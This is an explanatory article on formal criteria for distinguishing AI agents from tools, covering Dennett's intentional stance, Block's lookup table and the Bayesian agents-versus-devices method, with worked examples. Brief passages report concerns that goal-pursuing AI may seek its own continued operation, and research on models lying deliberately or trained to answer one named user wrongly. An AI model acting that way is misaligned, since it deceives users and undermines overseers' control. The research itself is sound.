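# Formal criteria for telling AI agents apart from AI tools

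## Agents, tools and the question the criteria answer

In artificial intelligence and related philosophy, an agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. A tool is useful to someone with goals, but the tool itself pursues none. A clerk looking for the cheapest flight is an agent, and the clerk's timetable is a tool. Many systems are harder to classify, and since the 1980s philosophers and computer scientists have proposed criteria that take facts about a system and give a verdict or score on whether it is an agent. Some criteria depend on how well an observer can predict the system by assuming that it has a goal. Others depend on whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, or on which parts it has, such as memory and perception.

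Large language models have made the question a practical one. A language model takes in text and returns text. Asked for the capital of Peru, it returns a line and stops. The same model can also run inside an action loop, software that feeds its outputs into the world and returns the results as new input. Weber (2026) describes this process in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. The model can only produce text, so it emits a call to an outside function, such as a search or a file edit. The surrounding software executes the call and puts the result into the model's next input. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable* (2026), the model Claude Fable 5 can work for days at a time in such a setting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the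 newer versions formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The learned numbers that determine how a model responds can be identical in the one-line answer and the days-long run.

Everyday usage of the word "agent" does not settle where the line between these two falls. Weber notes that some authors apply the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require outside functions, planning or some control over what happens next. Weber adopts the broad usage. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, requires a goal, a generator of courses of action, a memory and an interface to an environment, and concludes that a language model without memory is not an agent. Weber would count the same model as an agent, though Weber and Foster do not disagree about anything the model does.

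Older definitions differ just as widely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven. One, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that an observer can view as sensing its environment and acting on it, which would include an automatic door. Another, from 2023, requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified the behavior in advance. The European Union's AI Act regulates "AI systems" and deliberately leaves "agent" undefined, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues that the word is now used too loosely to be useful and needs a new definition.

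Some safety arguments depend on whether a system is an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the usual reasons for concern about agents: a system that competently pursues a goal may do harm in conditions its designers did not anticipate, and it may seek resources or its own continued operation as means to that goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, therefore want to be able to tell whether a given model is dangerously agentic, and to design systems that are not agentic at all, such as an oracle that only answers questions. Under such proposals, the claim that a system is not an agent is a claim about its safety.

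The claim that a system is only a tool might mean that it does nothing until someone prompts it, that no goal helps anyone predict its outputs, or that a developer fixed its behavior in advance. A system can fit one of these meanings and not another. A chess program may move only after its opponent has moved, but the easiest way to predict its moves may still be to assume that it wants to win. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a specified state, acts without prompting, but Foster does not count it as an agent because its developers wrote the rule it follows. A formal criterion is useful because it lets someone else check the claim and possibly find it false.

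### The ideas the criteria use

A toy example illustrates most of the technical vocabulary. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row, with cheese in the left or right square. Kenton and colleagues and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) use slightly different versions of this example.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks an action given what it observes. The mouse's policy might be to notice where the cheese is and go that way with probability 0.8. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system is supposed to prefer. In this example, it assigns +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The policy describes what the mouse does, and the utility function is a hypothesis about why. Behavior alone never shows whether this hypothesis is correct. Abel, Barreto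 and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall a classical result that a utility function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behavior, since it makes no action worse than another. Every criterion that infers goals from behavior therefore needs some further principle to rule out such trivial explanations.

Bayes' rule is a way to revise the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. The revised, or posterior, probability is the hypothesis's probability before the evidence (its prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. For example, an observer might think it equally likely that the mouse seeks cheese, going toward it with probability 0.8 each time, or that it moves at random, going toward it with probability 0.5. If the mouse then goes toward the cheese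 in three separate trials, the probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 under the first hypothesis and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the second. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability that the mouse seeks cheese is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 0.80.

Long sequences of actions have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn products into sums. Log-probabilities that use the natural logarithm are measured in nats. An event of probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69 nats and one of probability 0.8 has −0.22, so better predictions have log-probabilities closer to zero. Over the three trials, the cheese-seeking hypothesis has a log-probability of −0.67 and the random one −2.08. The difference of 1.41 nats is the weight of the evidence, and it is the natural logarithm of about 4.1, the ratio of 0.512 to 0.125.

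A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow. For the mouse, one arrow runs from its choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. An intervention sets a variable from outside to see what changes downstream. An experimenter who lifts the mouse into the left square may change whether it eats, but not the choice it had already made. Researchers write this intervention as do(position = left) to distinguish it from observing that the mouse is on the left. Similarly, a falling barometer needle is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Some criteria can be applied using only a record of what a system did, while others require evidence of what it would do under interventions, which is harder to get.

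### Four forms a criterion can take

The simplest criteria treat agency as a yes-or-no property. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. MacDermott and colleagues consider the lack of intermediate degrees a limitation, and their own measure is a single scale. For the mouse with two possible moves, the scale runs from 0 when the mouse moves at random to 0.69 nats when it always goes to the cheese.

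Some criteria return a number without being a scale in this sense. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) computes the posterior probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, the paper's term for a system best described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. A result of 0.6 would mean that the evidence slightly favors the agent description, not that the system is 60 percent of an agent. With more observation, the same system's number might move close to 0 or 1.

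Other criteria require every component on a list. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists five: standing intent, perception of the situation, appraisal of what is significant, selection of actions under constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is. A practical advantage of such a list is that the missing component explains a negative verdict. But the definition also accepts components that exist only in partial form, so the yes-or-no verdict still depends on deciding how much of each component is enough.

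The remaining form is a profile, which rates a system on several dimensions without adding up the ratings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The philosopher Leonard Dung uses five dimensions, some of which he takes to be related. He points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that it may not make sense to ask which of two systems has more agency, because each may rate higher on some dimension. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, which is more coherent than a human in pursuing its goal but has far fewer options.

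Choosing a threshold turns a scale into a yes-or-no property, and choosing weights turns a profile into a scale. Either choice is an assumption that the criterion does not supply. This matters for the safety claim because "this system is not an agent" means that at least one component is absent under a list, but has no definite meaning under a scale or a profile until someone specifies how low the system must score and on which dimensions.

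### What belongs to the system and what to the observer

Some criteria for agency depend only on the system being judged, while others depend partly on who is judging it. Similarly, the number of words on a page is a fact about the page, but how easy the page is to read depends partly on the reader. This distinction does not correspond to the division of the criteria into four forms.

Orseau and colleagues say explicitly that the answer to their question depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of description. In the mouse example, an observer who initially gives the cheese-seeking hypothesis a probability of only 0.1 reaches 0.31 after the same three trials, instead of 0.80. Such differences due to prior knowledge tend to shrink as evidence accumulates. If the mouse moved toward the cheese in ten out of ten trials, the two observers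 would reach 0.92 and 0.99.

Some disagreements about whether a system is an agent persist however long observers watch it. Kenton and colleagues point out that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeler includes in the causal graph, a choice they call a frame. More broadly, a frame consists of the observer's prior choices, such as where the system's boundary lies and which variables count as its actions. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott and colleagues, gives the example of a Mr Jones whose garden sprinkler has broken. He has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have plenty in one that includes his walks around the garden. Two observers who use these models will not come to agree by watching him longer, because they are asking about different things.

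Abel and colleagues take this furthest. They argue that any measurement of agency requires choices about the system's boundary, the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting, and that these choices are arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then depend on a perspective and would not be an objective feature of a system. This objection seems too quick, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and everyone who uses the same frame can measure the same speed. The objection is stronger against the claim that the choices are arbitrary. If nothing favors one set of choices over another, a developer could pick the set that gives the convenient verdict. Abel and colleagues leave open how to make these choices, and their argument is philosophical,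 not a formal proof.

Dung holds a position in between. He thinks minimal goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behavior, but that we discern these patterns by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as rational and as having beliefs and desires. Whichever view is right, a claim that an AI system is not an agent is incomplete until we specify whether the system is the language model alone or the model together with its loop and any memory the loop maintains.

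### The recurring test cases

A handful of examples come up again and again in this literature, mostly because each of them separates two things that usually go together.

- A rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, though nobody shaped it or put it there for that. The example comes from Kenton and colleagues.
- A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold. Orseau and colleagues, who take the case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, note that two descriptions of similar length fit it: a reaction to the temperature, or an aim to keep the room near the chosen setting.
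- A frozen game-playing policy is a trained policy whose parameters no longer change. The usual instance is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays go at a high level even without searching through future moves. Training selected its moves for winning, but the training is over.
- A recommender system picks articles or videos that users are likely to click on. What it shows them may also change their opinions, and some researchers worry that it will nudge people toward extreme views because those make clicks easier to predict. The difficulty is to tell an influence that the system pursues from one that merely happens.
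- A language model appears twice, alone and in an action loop. Its parameters can be the same both times, while its memory, its reach into the world and the length of its task differ.

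## The intentional stance: agents as systems best predicted by beliefs and desires

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. The player could instead take the design stance, assuming that the machine works as its makers intended and following its program, but in 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to do this. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player works out the most rational move, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it.

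People switch between stances all the time. From the design stance, anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that this stance fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then only physics can predict what the clock will do. Physical predictions are the most reliable and intentional ones the least, but intentional predictions take far less work.

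Predictions from the intentional stance rarely narrow a chess player's options to a single move. Dennett estimates that they leave perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. In a position with 36 legal moves, an observer who knows only the rules gives each move a probability of 1/36, which is a log probability of −3.58 nats. An observer who correctly narrows the choice to six equally likely moves gives the actual move a probability of 1/6, or −1.79 nats. Over 40 such moves, the second observer's total log score would be about 72 nats higher, even though their guess at the exact move would usually be wrong.

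### How to apply the stance

*True Believers* sets out the procedure step by step. Dennett's 1971 example, a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, illustrates it.

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe. The rule is to attribute every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The mouse has seen both holes, so it believes that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right.
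3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the basic list includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and they also want whatever they believe to be the best means to these. The mouse wants to eat and to avoid the cat.
4. Predict that it will do what best serves those desires if those beliefs are true. The mouse will go right.

"Ought" here refers to what a well-designed system would believe and want in that position, not to a moral duty. Real systems fall short of this. According to Dennett, when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the system lacked some information or weighed its goals differently, and only later doubt its rationality. If predictions keep failing, we give up the intentional stance and look for a design-stance description.

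An observer who is free to add another false belief after every failed prediction could explain any behavior. Dennett guards against this by requiring that false beliefs have a history, such as a misperception or a lie someone told. In Dennett (1991), *Real Patterns*, an interpreter is losing the argument if they have to claim that a woman mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates. But there is no rule for how many such stories an interpretation can include before it should be rejected.

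### Why beliefs and desires come in pairs

The procedure assigns beliefs and desires together because behavior alone can't separate them. If a man stands under a tree, this suggests that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry. It suggests that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett notes that this circularity defeated earlier attempts to define belief and desire in terms of behavior.

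Different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same act. Suppose that a walker loses 1 unit of time by stopping, and that getting soaked is as bad as losing L units. If the walker thinks rain has probability p, it makes sense to shelter when p × L is greater than 1. Someone who thinks rain fairly likely and only mildly dislikes getting wet (p = 0.6, L = 2) will shelter, and so will someone who thinks rain unlikely but hates getting wet (p = 0.15, L = 10). An observer who sees the walker shelter can infer only that p × L is greater than 1. Even opposite desires can lead to the same act. When the mouse in the row of three squares goes left, it may want cheese and think the cheese is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and think it is on the right.

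Dennett breaks the circle by assuming that a system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Natural selection has produced animals that mostly believe what is true and want what they need, so "the mouse hates cheese" is a poor first guess. This assumption works less well for artificial systems. A chess program has an obvious goal, but what a general-purpose language model ought to want is much less obvious, so an observer has less basis for assuming either its beliefs or its desires in order to infer the other. This does not settle whether agency has separable parts.

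### What makes something an intentional system

In *True Believers*, an intentional system is one whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy. Something holds a particular belief if and only if it is an intentional system and the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2009) keeps almost the same wording but replaces "reliably" with "usefully", as List (2024) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* The definition doesn't depend on what the system is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious.

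Dennett's view of what follows from the definition changed. In 1971 he held that a thing was an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, and that whether a chess computer really had beliefs did not matter. By 1981 he held that any system that meets the definition is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He admitted that his earlier presentations had invited a subjective reading, which he now rejected. On his later view, an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

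The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this claim with a thought experiment about Martians so good at physics that they can predict human beings particle by particle. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. This raises the question of whether we have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers.

Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but would not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. These physically different events are all ways of ordering the shares, and a list of particle positions leaves that out. This seems right, but it establishes only that the intentional description captures a regularity, which is less than most people mean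 by saying that somebody believes something.

"Reliably" and "voluminously" have no numerical cutoffs, so a yes-or-no verdict again depends on the threshold chosen. Orseau and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of two descriptions.

### The charge of useful fiction

*Real Patterns* addresses the objection that, even if all this is true, beliefs and desires are only a convenient fiction. It uses a test from information theory. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

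Dennett illustrates the test with pictures of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then specifying which dots are exceptions can take fewer. The bars themselves take few bits to describe, and if 9 dots are wrong, an efficient code can identify them in about 70 bits. With 225 wrong dots, the exceptions take about 725 bits, which still leaves a saving. With 450, they take about 895, and adding the description of the bars eliminates the saving. At that point the picture contains no bars, even if a program that draws bars produced it. Martínez and a coauthor have since proposed a simpler formal criterion in the same tradition, based on the length of the shortest program that generates the data.

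The same reasoning applies to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. If exactly three of a cell's neighbors are on, the cell is on at the next step; if exactly two are on, it stays as it was; otherwise it is off. Given the current state of the grid, the rule is enough to predict every later state perfectly. People have shown that a general-purpose computer can exist on such a grid, so a chess program can too, though it might fill some ten trillion cells. An observer who recognizes the configuration as a chess player can guess its next move by thinking about chess for a minute, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

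Dennett concedes that the same behavior can contain more than one real pattern. Two observers, Brown and Jones, might interpret a woman named Ella differently and both predict her well, each treating different failed predictions as noise. They could disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even if Brown turns out to be right about that, Jones may have been right just as often elsewhere, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact need settle whose interpretation is correct. This is a problem for using the criterion for safety, because two evaluators could agree that an AI system is an agent, both have good track records, and still disagree about whether it will do something terrible.

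List suggests a more realist way to use the intentional stance, in which its success is evidence that a system is an agent but doesn't define agency, just as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive, though people can drive without one. Unlike Dennett's definition, this version allows the stance to succeed on a system that isn't an agent, or fail on one that is. It therefore needs a separate account of what agency is.

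### Is the criterion too liberal?

Stephen Stich writes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett acknowledges how broad this criterion is. *True Believers* applies the stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician described as wanting the best way to the ground.

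The intentional stance can be applied to any object, which raises the worry that everything would count as an agent. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it from the stance. We already knew that it would not move, and we invented beliefs and desires to match. A rock that happens to block a pipe is excluded for the same reason.

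The thermostat is harder to exclude, and Dennett allows it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Even these descriptions are too specific, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about temperature only because someone connected it to a thermometer and a boiler. Suppose engineers let it see people shivering, tell it that it is in Winnipeg in December and have it buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the same device could do and makes its states more definitely about heat and this room, but Dennett sees no point at which real belief begins.

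Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, under which behavior should be explained by beliefs and desires only when doing so unites events that no single mechanistic explanation covers. An animal meets this condition because it seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A simple thermostat fails it because one mechanism explains every closing of the switch. Bennett's rule thus includes the animal and excludes the thermostat, as most people want, but it requires the observer to know something about the mechanism, which Dennett's criterion was meant to make unnecessary.

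### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behavior alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason. He was attacking a behavioral definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Block imagines a machine that meets this definition for an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When a judge types a first remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. It would answer as well as a person, but it only looks things up. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, and therefore that the kind of processing behind the behavior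 matters. The same argument applies to agency, because if the programmers wrote the replies of somebody who wants to sell a car, we could predict the machine very well by treating it as a determined car seller.

Dennett does not discuss the machine in *True Believers*, but his argument there supports a reply. Small increases in what a system can handle tend to multiply its internal complexity, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. If a judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, a table for ten turns would need about 10³⁰ entries, and each further turn would multiply that by 1,000. A brain is small and fast, so it must use a far more efficient method. This is one reason Dennett thinks his apparently shallow criterion severely constrains what a true believer can be like inside.

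This reply is an incomplete defense of the definition, because Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable, and it is. The reply is much better as a guide to evidence, since nobody who meets a system with broad, flexible competence needs to worry that it is a lookup table. In narrow domains, however, such tables exist. Chess programs already use tables that list the best move for every position with a handful of pieces, and the easiest way to predict what such a table will return is to assume that it wants to win. Dennett's definition therefore counts the table as an intentional system within those positions, though many people would say that any pursuit of winning took place when a computer worked out the entries.

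*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

### Testing the stance on language models

Experimenters can test Dennett's criterion. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single degree of belief inferred from some of a model's answers predicts its other answers.

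Nine models were tested on 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each case, they answered three questions about how likely the event was and 13 about what to decide. One decision question, such as whether to screen the patient, came without stakes. The other 12 stated the stakes in one of three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen if the probability is at least 20 percent, to consider a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, or to assume that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless screening. Someone who maximizes expected value would make the same decision under all three.

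Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assumes that one hidden number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision it says that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0,

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β depend on the question. The restriction to this simple form is essential, because a flexible enough formula could encode any behavior at all in a single number. Here a stronger belief must always make "yes" more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 2 and that α puts the tipping point at 20 percent. A model with z = 0.4 would then say yes with probability 0.88, and one with z = 0.1 with probability 0.16.

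The researchers estimated these quantities on some cases and tested them on others. They inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the more capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent, and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and predictability broadly rose with capability across the nine models, which ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

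Two further results show that this is more than a curve fitted after the fact. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate when a way of stating the stakes, or a whole domain, was left out of the fitting. For those same models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

This is good evidence for the belief half of Dennett's criterion, at least in one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts. It is much weaker evidence for the desire half, because the prompts mostly supplied the desires. A medical calculator that estimates the risk of kidney disease and compares it with a threshold the doctor enters would pass the same test, even though it is clearly a tool.

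The experiment does contain a hint about desires. The strongest model's tipping points were close to those the prompts specified, while weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this difference. As with the man under the tree, a model that declines to risk 1 point to win 2 on an event it calls 40 percent likely may really believe that the chance is below a third, or it may mind losing a point more than it values winning one.

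### What could a language model want?

Smolin and Wilder quote a criterion from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025) that is close to Dennett's. Under this criterion, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The hypothesis has to be specific enough that its predictions could turn out wrong. For example, the hypothesis that a model wants to carry out the user's instructions predicts that its tipping point will move when the user changes the stakes. By this standard, that hypothesis has some support for GPT-5.6 Terra and less for the weaker models.

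The criterion also requires deciding what to treat as the system. The candidates include the trained model, a single conversation with it, and a character it plays across many conversations. Smolin and Wilder show that the choice matters. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, and sampled five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Conversations with the same model therefore share much of what one would call its beliefs, but far from all.

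Text that someone else puts into the conversation can also change which beliefs and desires we attribute to a model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) report that clear examples of models lying on purpose are hard to identify. Suppose a model says something false after reading a long prompt. Three different combinations of belief and desire predict that statement. The model may know the truth and want to mislead the user. The prompt may have changed what it believes, so the statement is honest. Or the model may be playing a deceptive character because the prompt instructs it to, without trying to make the user believe something false.

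People also play parts and change their minds, but actors stop performing, and friends can judge what a person believes and wants from years of other behavior. Someone attributing beliefs and desires to a language model from a conversation may have only a few pages of text, much of which they wrote themselves.

It helps to change the situation so that the candidate explanations predict different behavior. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly isn't fooled, the second explanation looks better. The same check would work on another of their examples, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. If it still answers wrongly after Alice has shown that she knows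 the right answer, it is probably not trying to mislead her.

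## Agents versus devices: comparing two descriptions by probability

Dennett's criterion needs a cutoff but doesn't provide one. Orseau and colleagues (2018) avoid the need for a cutoff by comparing the intentional stance with an alternative. An observer describes the same behavior as that of an agent and as that of a device, then calculates which description makes the behavior more probable. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description consists of a utility function, and the observer derives the outputs by assuming that the system approximately maximizes it.

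Orseau and colleagues equate device descriptions with Dennett's physical stance and leave out the design stance. But a rule like "turn right at a wall" contains no physics, so it seems closer to the design stance, though changing the label doesn't affect the calculation.

### Two mixtures and a posterior

At each time step, the system receives an input and returns an output. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, so the method considers a whole set of them. Each device d is a function that assigns probabilities to the next output, given everything that has happened so far, and has a prior weight w_d. The weights add up to 1. If the system is a device, the probability of its outputs y given its inputs x is the weighted average

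M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x).

Such an average is called a mixture. The agent mixture has the same form, but the sum runs over utility functions u:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x),

where π_u is the behavior to expect from a system that pursues u. The observer gives each mixture a prior probability of ½. These priors cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

This formula assumes that one of the two mixtures accounts for the behavior. It still classifies a system that fits neither, based on which mixture fits less badly.

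### The model of an imperfect agent

To work out π_u, the observer first finds the best actions at each step, meaning those with the highest expected utility when later utility counts for less. A perfect agent would always take one of them. Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues use an ε-greedy model, which is common in reinforcement learning. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If b of the A possible actions tie for best, each of these has probability (1 − ε)/b, and each of the others has probability ε/(A − b).

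The observer doesn't know ε either. Treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averaging over them gives an exact formula. For T steps, of which k were best actions,

π_u(y | x) = [∏ 1/b] × [∏ 1/(A − b)] × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)].

The first product runs over the steps where the system took a best action and the second over the other steps. C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T.

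For example, suppose a system takes ten steps, with four possible moves and one best move at each step. If it always makes the best move, the formula gives a probability of 1/11, which is a negative log-likelihood of 2.4 nats (lower is better). If it makes one mistake, the formula gives 1/3 × 1/(11 × 10) = 1/330, or 5.8 nats. Guessing every move at random would give 13.9 nats, so the goal remains a good explanation despite the mistake.

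This model also rules out the utility function that gives zero to every outcome as a useful description. With that function, all four moves tie for best, so each has a probability of at most ¼, which is no better than guessing.

The model's weakness is that it treats all mistakes as equally likely. A mediocre chess player often misses a deep combination but rarely gives away the queen, and is still clearly trying to win. MacDermott and colleagues later derived a different model of imperfect behavior from the principle of maximum entropy.

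### Six trajectories on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with walls and four colored balloons. A triangle moved up, down, left or right in sequences the experimenters had chosen. Because the triangle had no true goal to check the results against, they judged the method by whether its results looked sensible.

The agent mixture contained four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. The observer assumed that the agent knew the map, so the method inferred only the agent's desires, not its beliefs.

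The device mixture contained rules that react to the triangle's last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead: a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts, and more than 10¹⁴ ways to assign one move to each. The mixture also allows for chance. Within each context it treats every set of probabilities for the four moves as equally likely, so if the triangle has been in a context n times and made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, the probability of those moves is

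6 × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

and the total probability is the product over all contexts. If the triangle makes the same move on all six visits to a context, this gives 1/84, or 4.4 nats.

The table gives the cost of each trajectory in nats under the two mixtures.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
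| Indirect route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (0.92) |

For the magenta balloon, the difference between 18.16 and 11.31 favors the agent description by 6.85 nats, so the trajectory is e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under that description as under the device description. The posterior probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or 0.999. The paper's separately printed posteriors for circling and wall-following don't quite match the figures in the table, but like those figures, they strongly favor a device.

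Circling is easy to describe as a device. A tight loop that uses four contexts about six times each should have a log loss of around 18 nats, in line with the reported figure. The agent mixture predicts circling worse than random guessing, which would have a loss of 25 × ln 4, or 34.7 nats. Wall-following looks a little more purposeful, but Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once we notice that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes it just as well as saying that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

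The trip to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as agent behavior because the balloon is hard to reach, and simple reactions would be unlikely to get there at all.

In the switching trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. People often change their minds like this, so Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent mixture that allows the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The trajectory's negative log-probability is 30.30 nats under this version, 64.49 under the device hypothesis, and 92.14 under the agent mixture without switching. Lower values mean a better fit, so the posterior probability that the triangle is an agent is almost 1 if agents can change goals and about one in a trillion if they cannot.

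Neither description predicts the random moves well. Uniform guessing would give a total log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 steps, and both mixtures do worse than that. The posterior of 0.92 for "device" means only that the device mixture predicts the moves slightly less badly than the agent mixture.

### Simplicity and speed as priors

The grid experiments used short, hand-picked lists. For a general method, Orseau and colleagues propose the Solomonoff prior, which considers every computable device and assigns a weight of 2^−ℓ to a device whose shortest description is ℓ bits long. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, but it limits prediction error. If a device with a 100-bit description predicts the system correctly, the total log loss of the weighted mixture of all devices exceeds that device's by at most 100 bits, however long the observer watches.

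The same prior can apply to utility functions, where it penalizes goals made up to fit the behavior. A utility function that rewards exactly the 20 moves a system made would predict them perfectly. But listing 20 moves with four options each takes 40 bits, so the prior gives this function a weight of 2^−40, which equals the probability of guessing all the moves by chance.

The Solomonoff prior limits how strongly the evidence can favor the agent description. A program that takes a utility function and works out the best actions is also a function from inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device. If the planning part of this program takes c bits, then any agent has a device description at most about c bits longer than its utility function. The odds in favor of "agent" can therefore never exceed about 2^c to 1, while the odds in favor of "device" have no such limit. Suppose a courier always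 takes the same wrong turn. The agent description treats each wrong turn as a new random mistake, so its probability falls every time, while a device description can include the wrong turn once. With enough data, the device description becomes more probable, even though the courier is obviously trying to deliver parcels.

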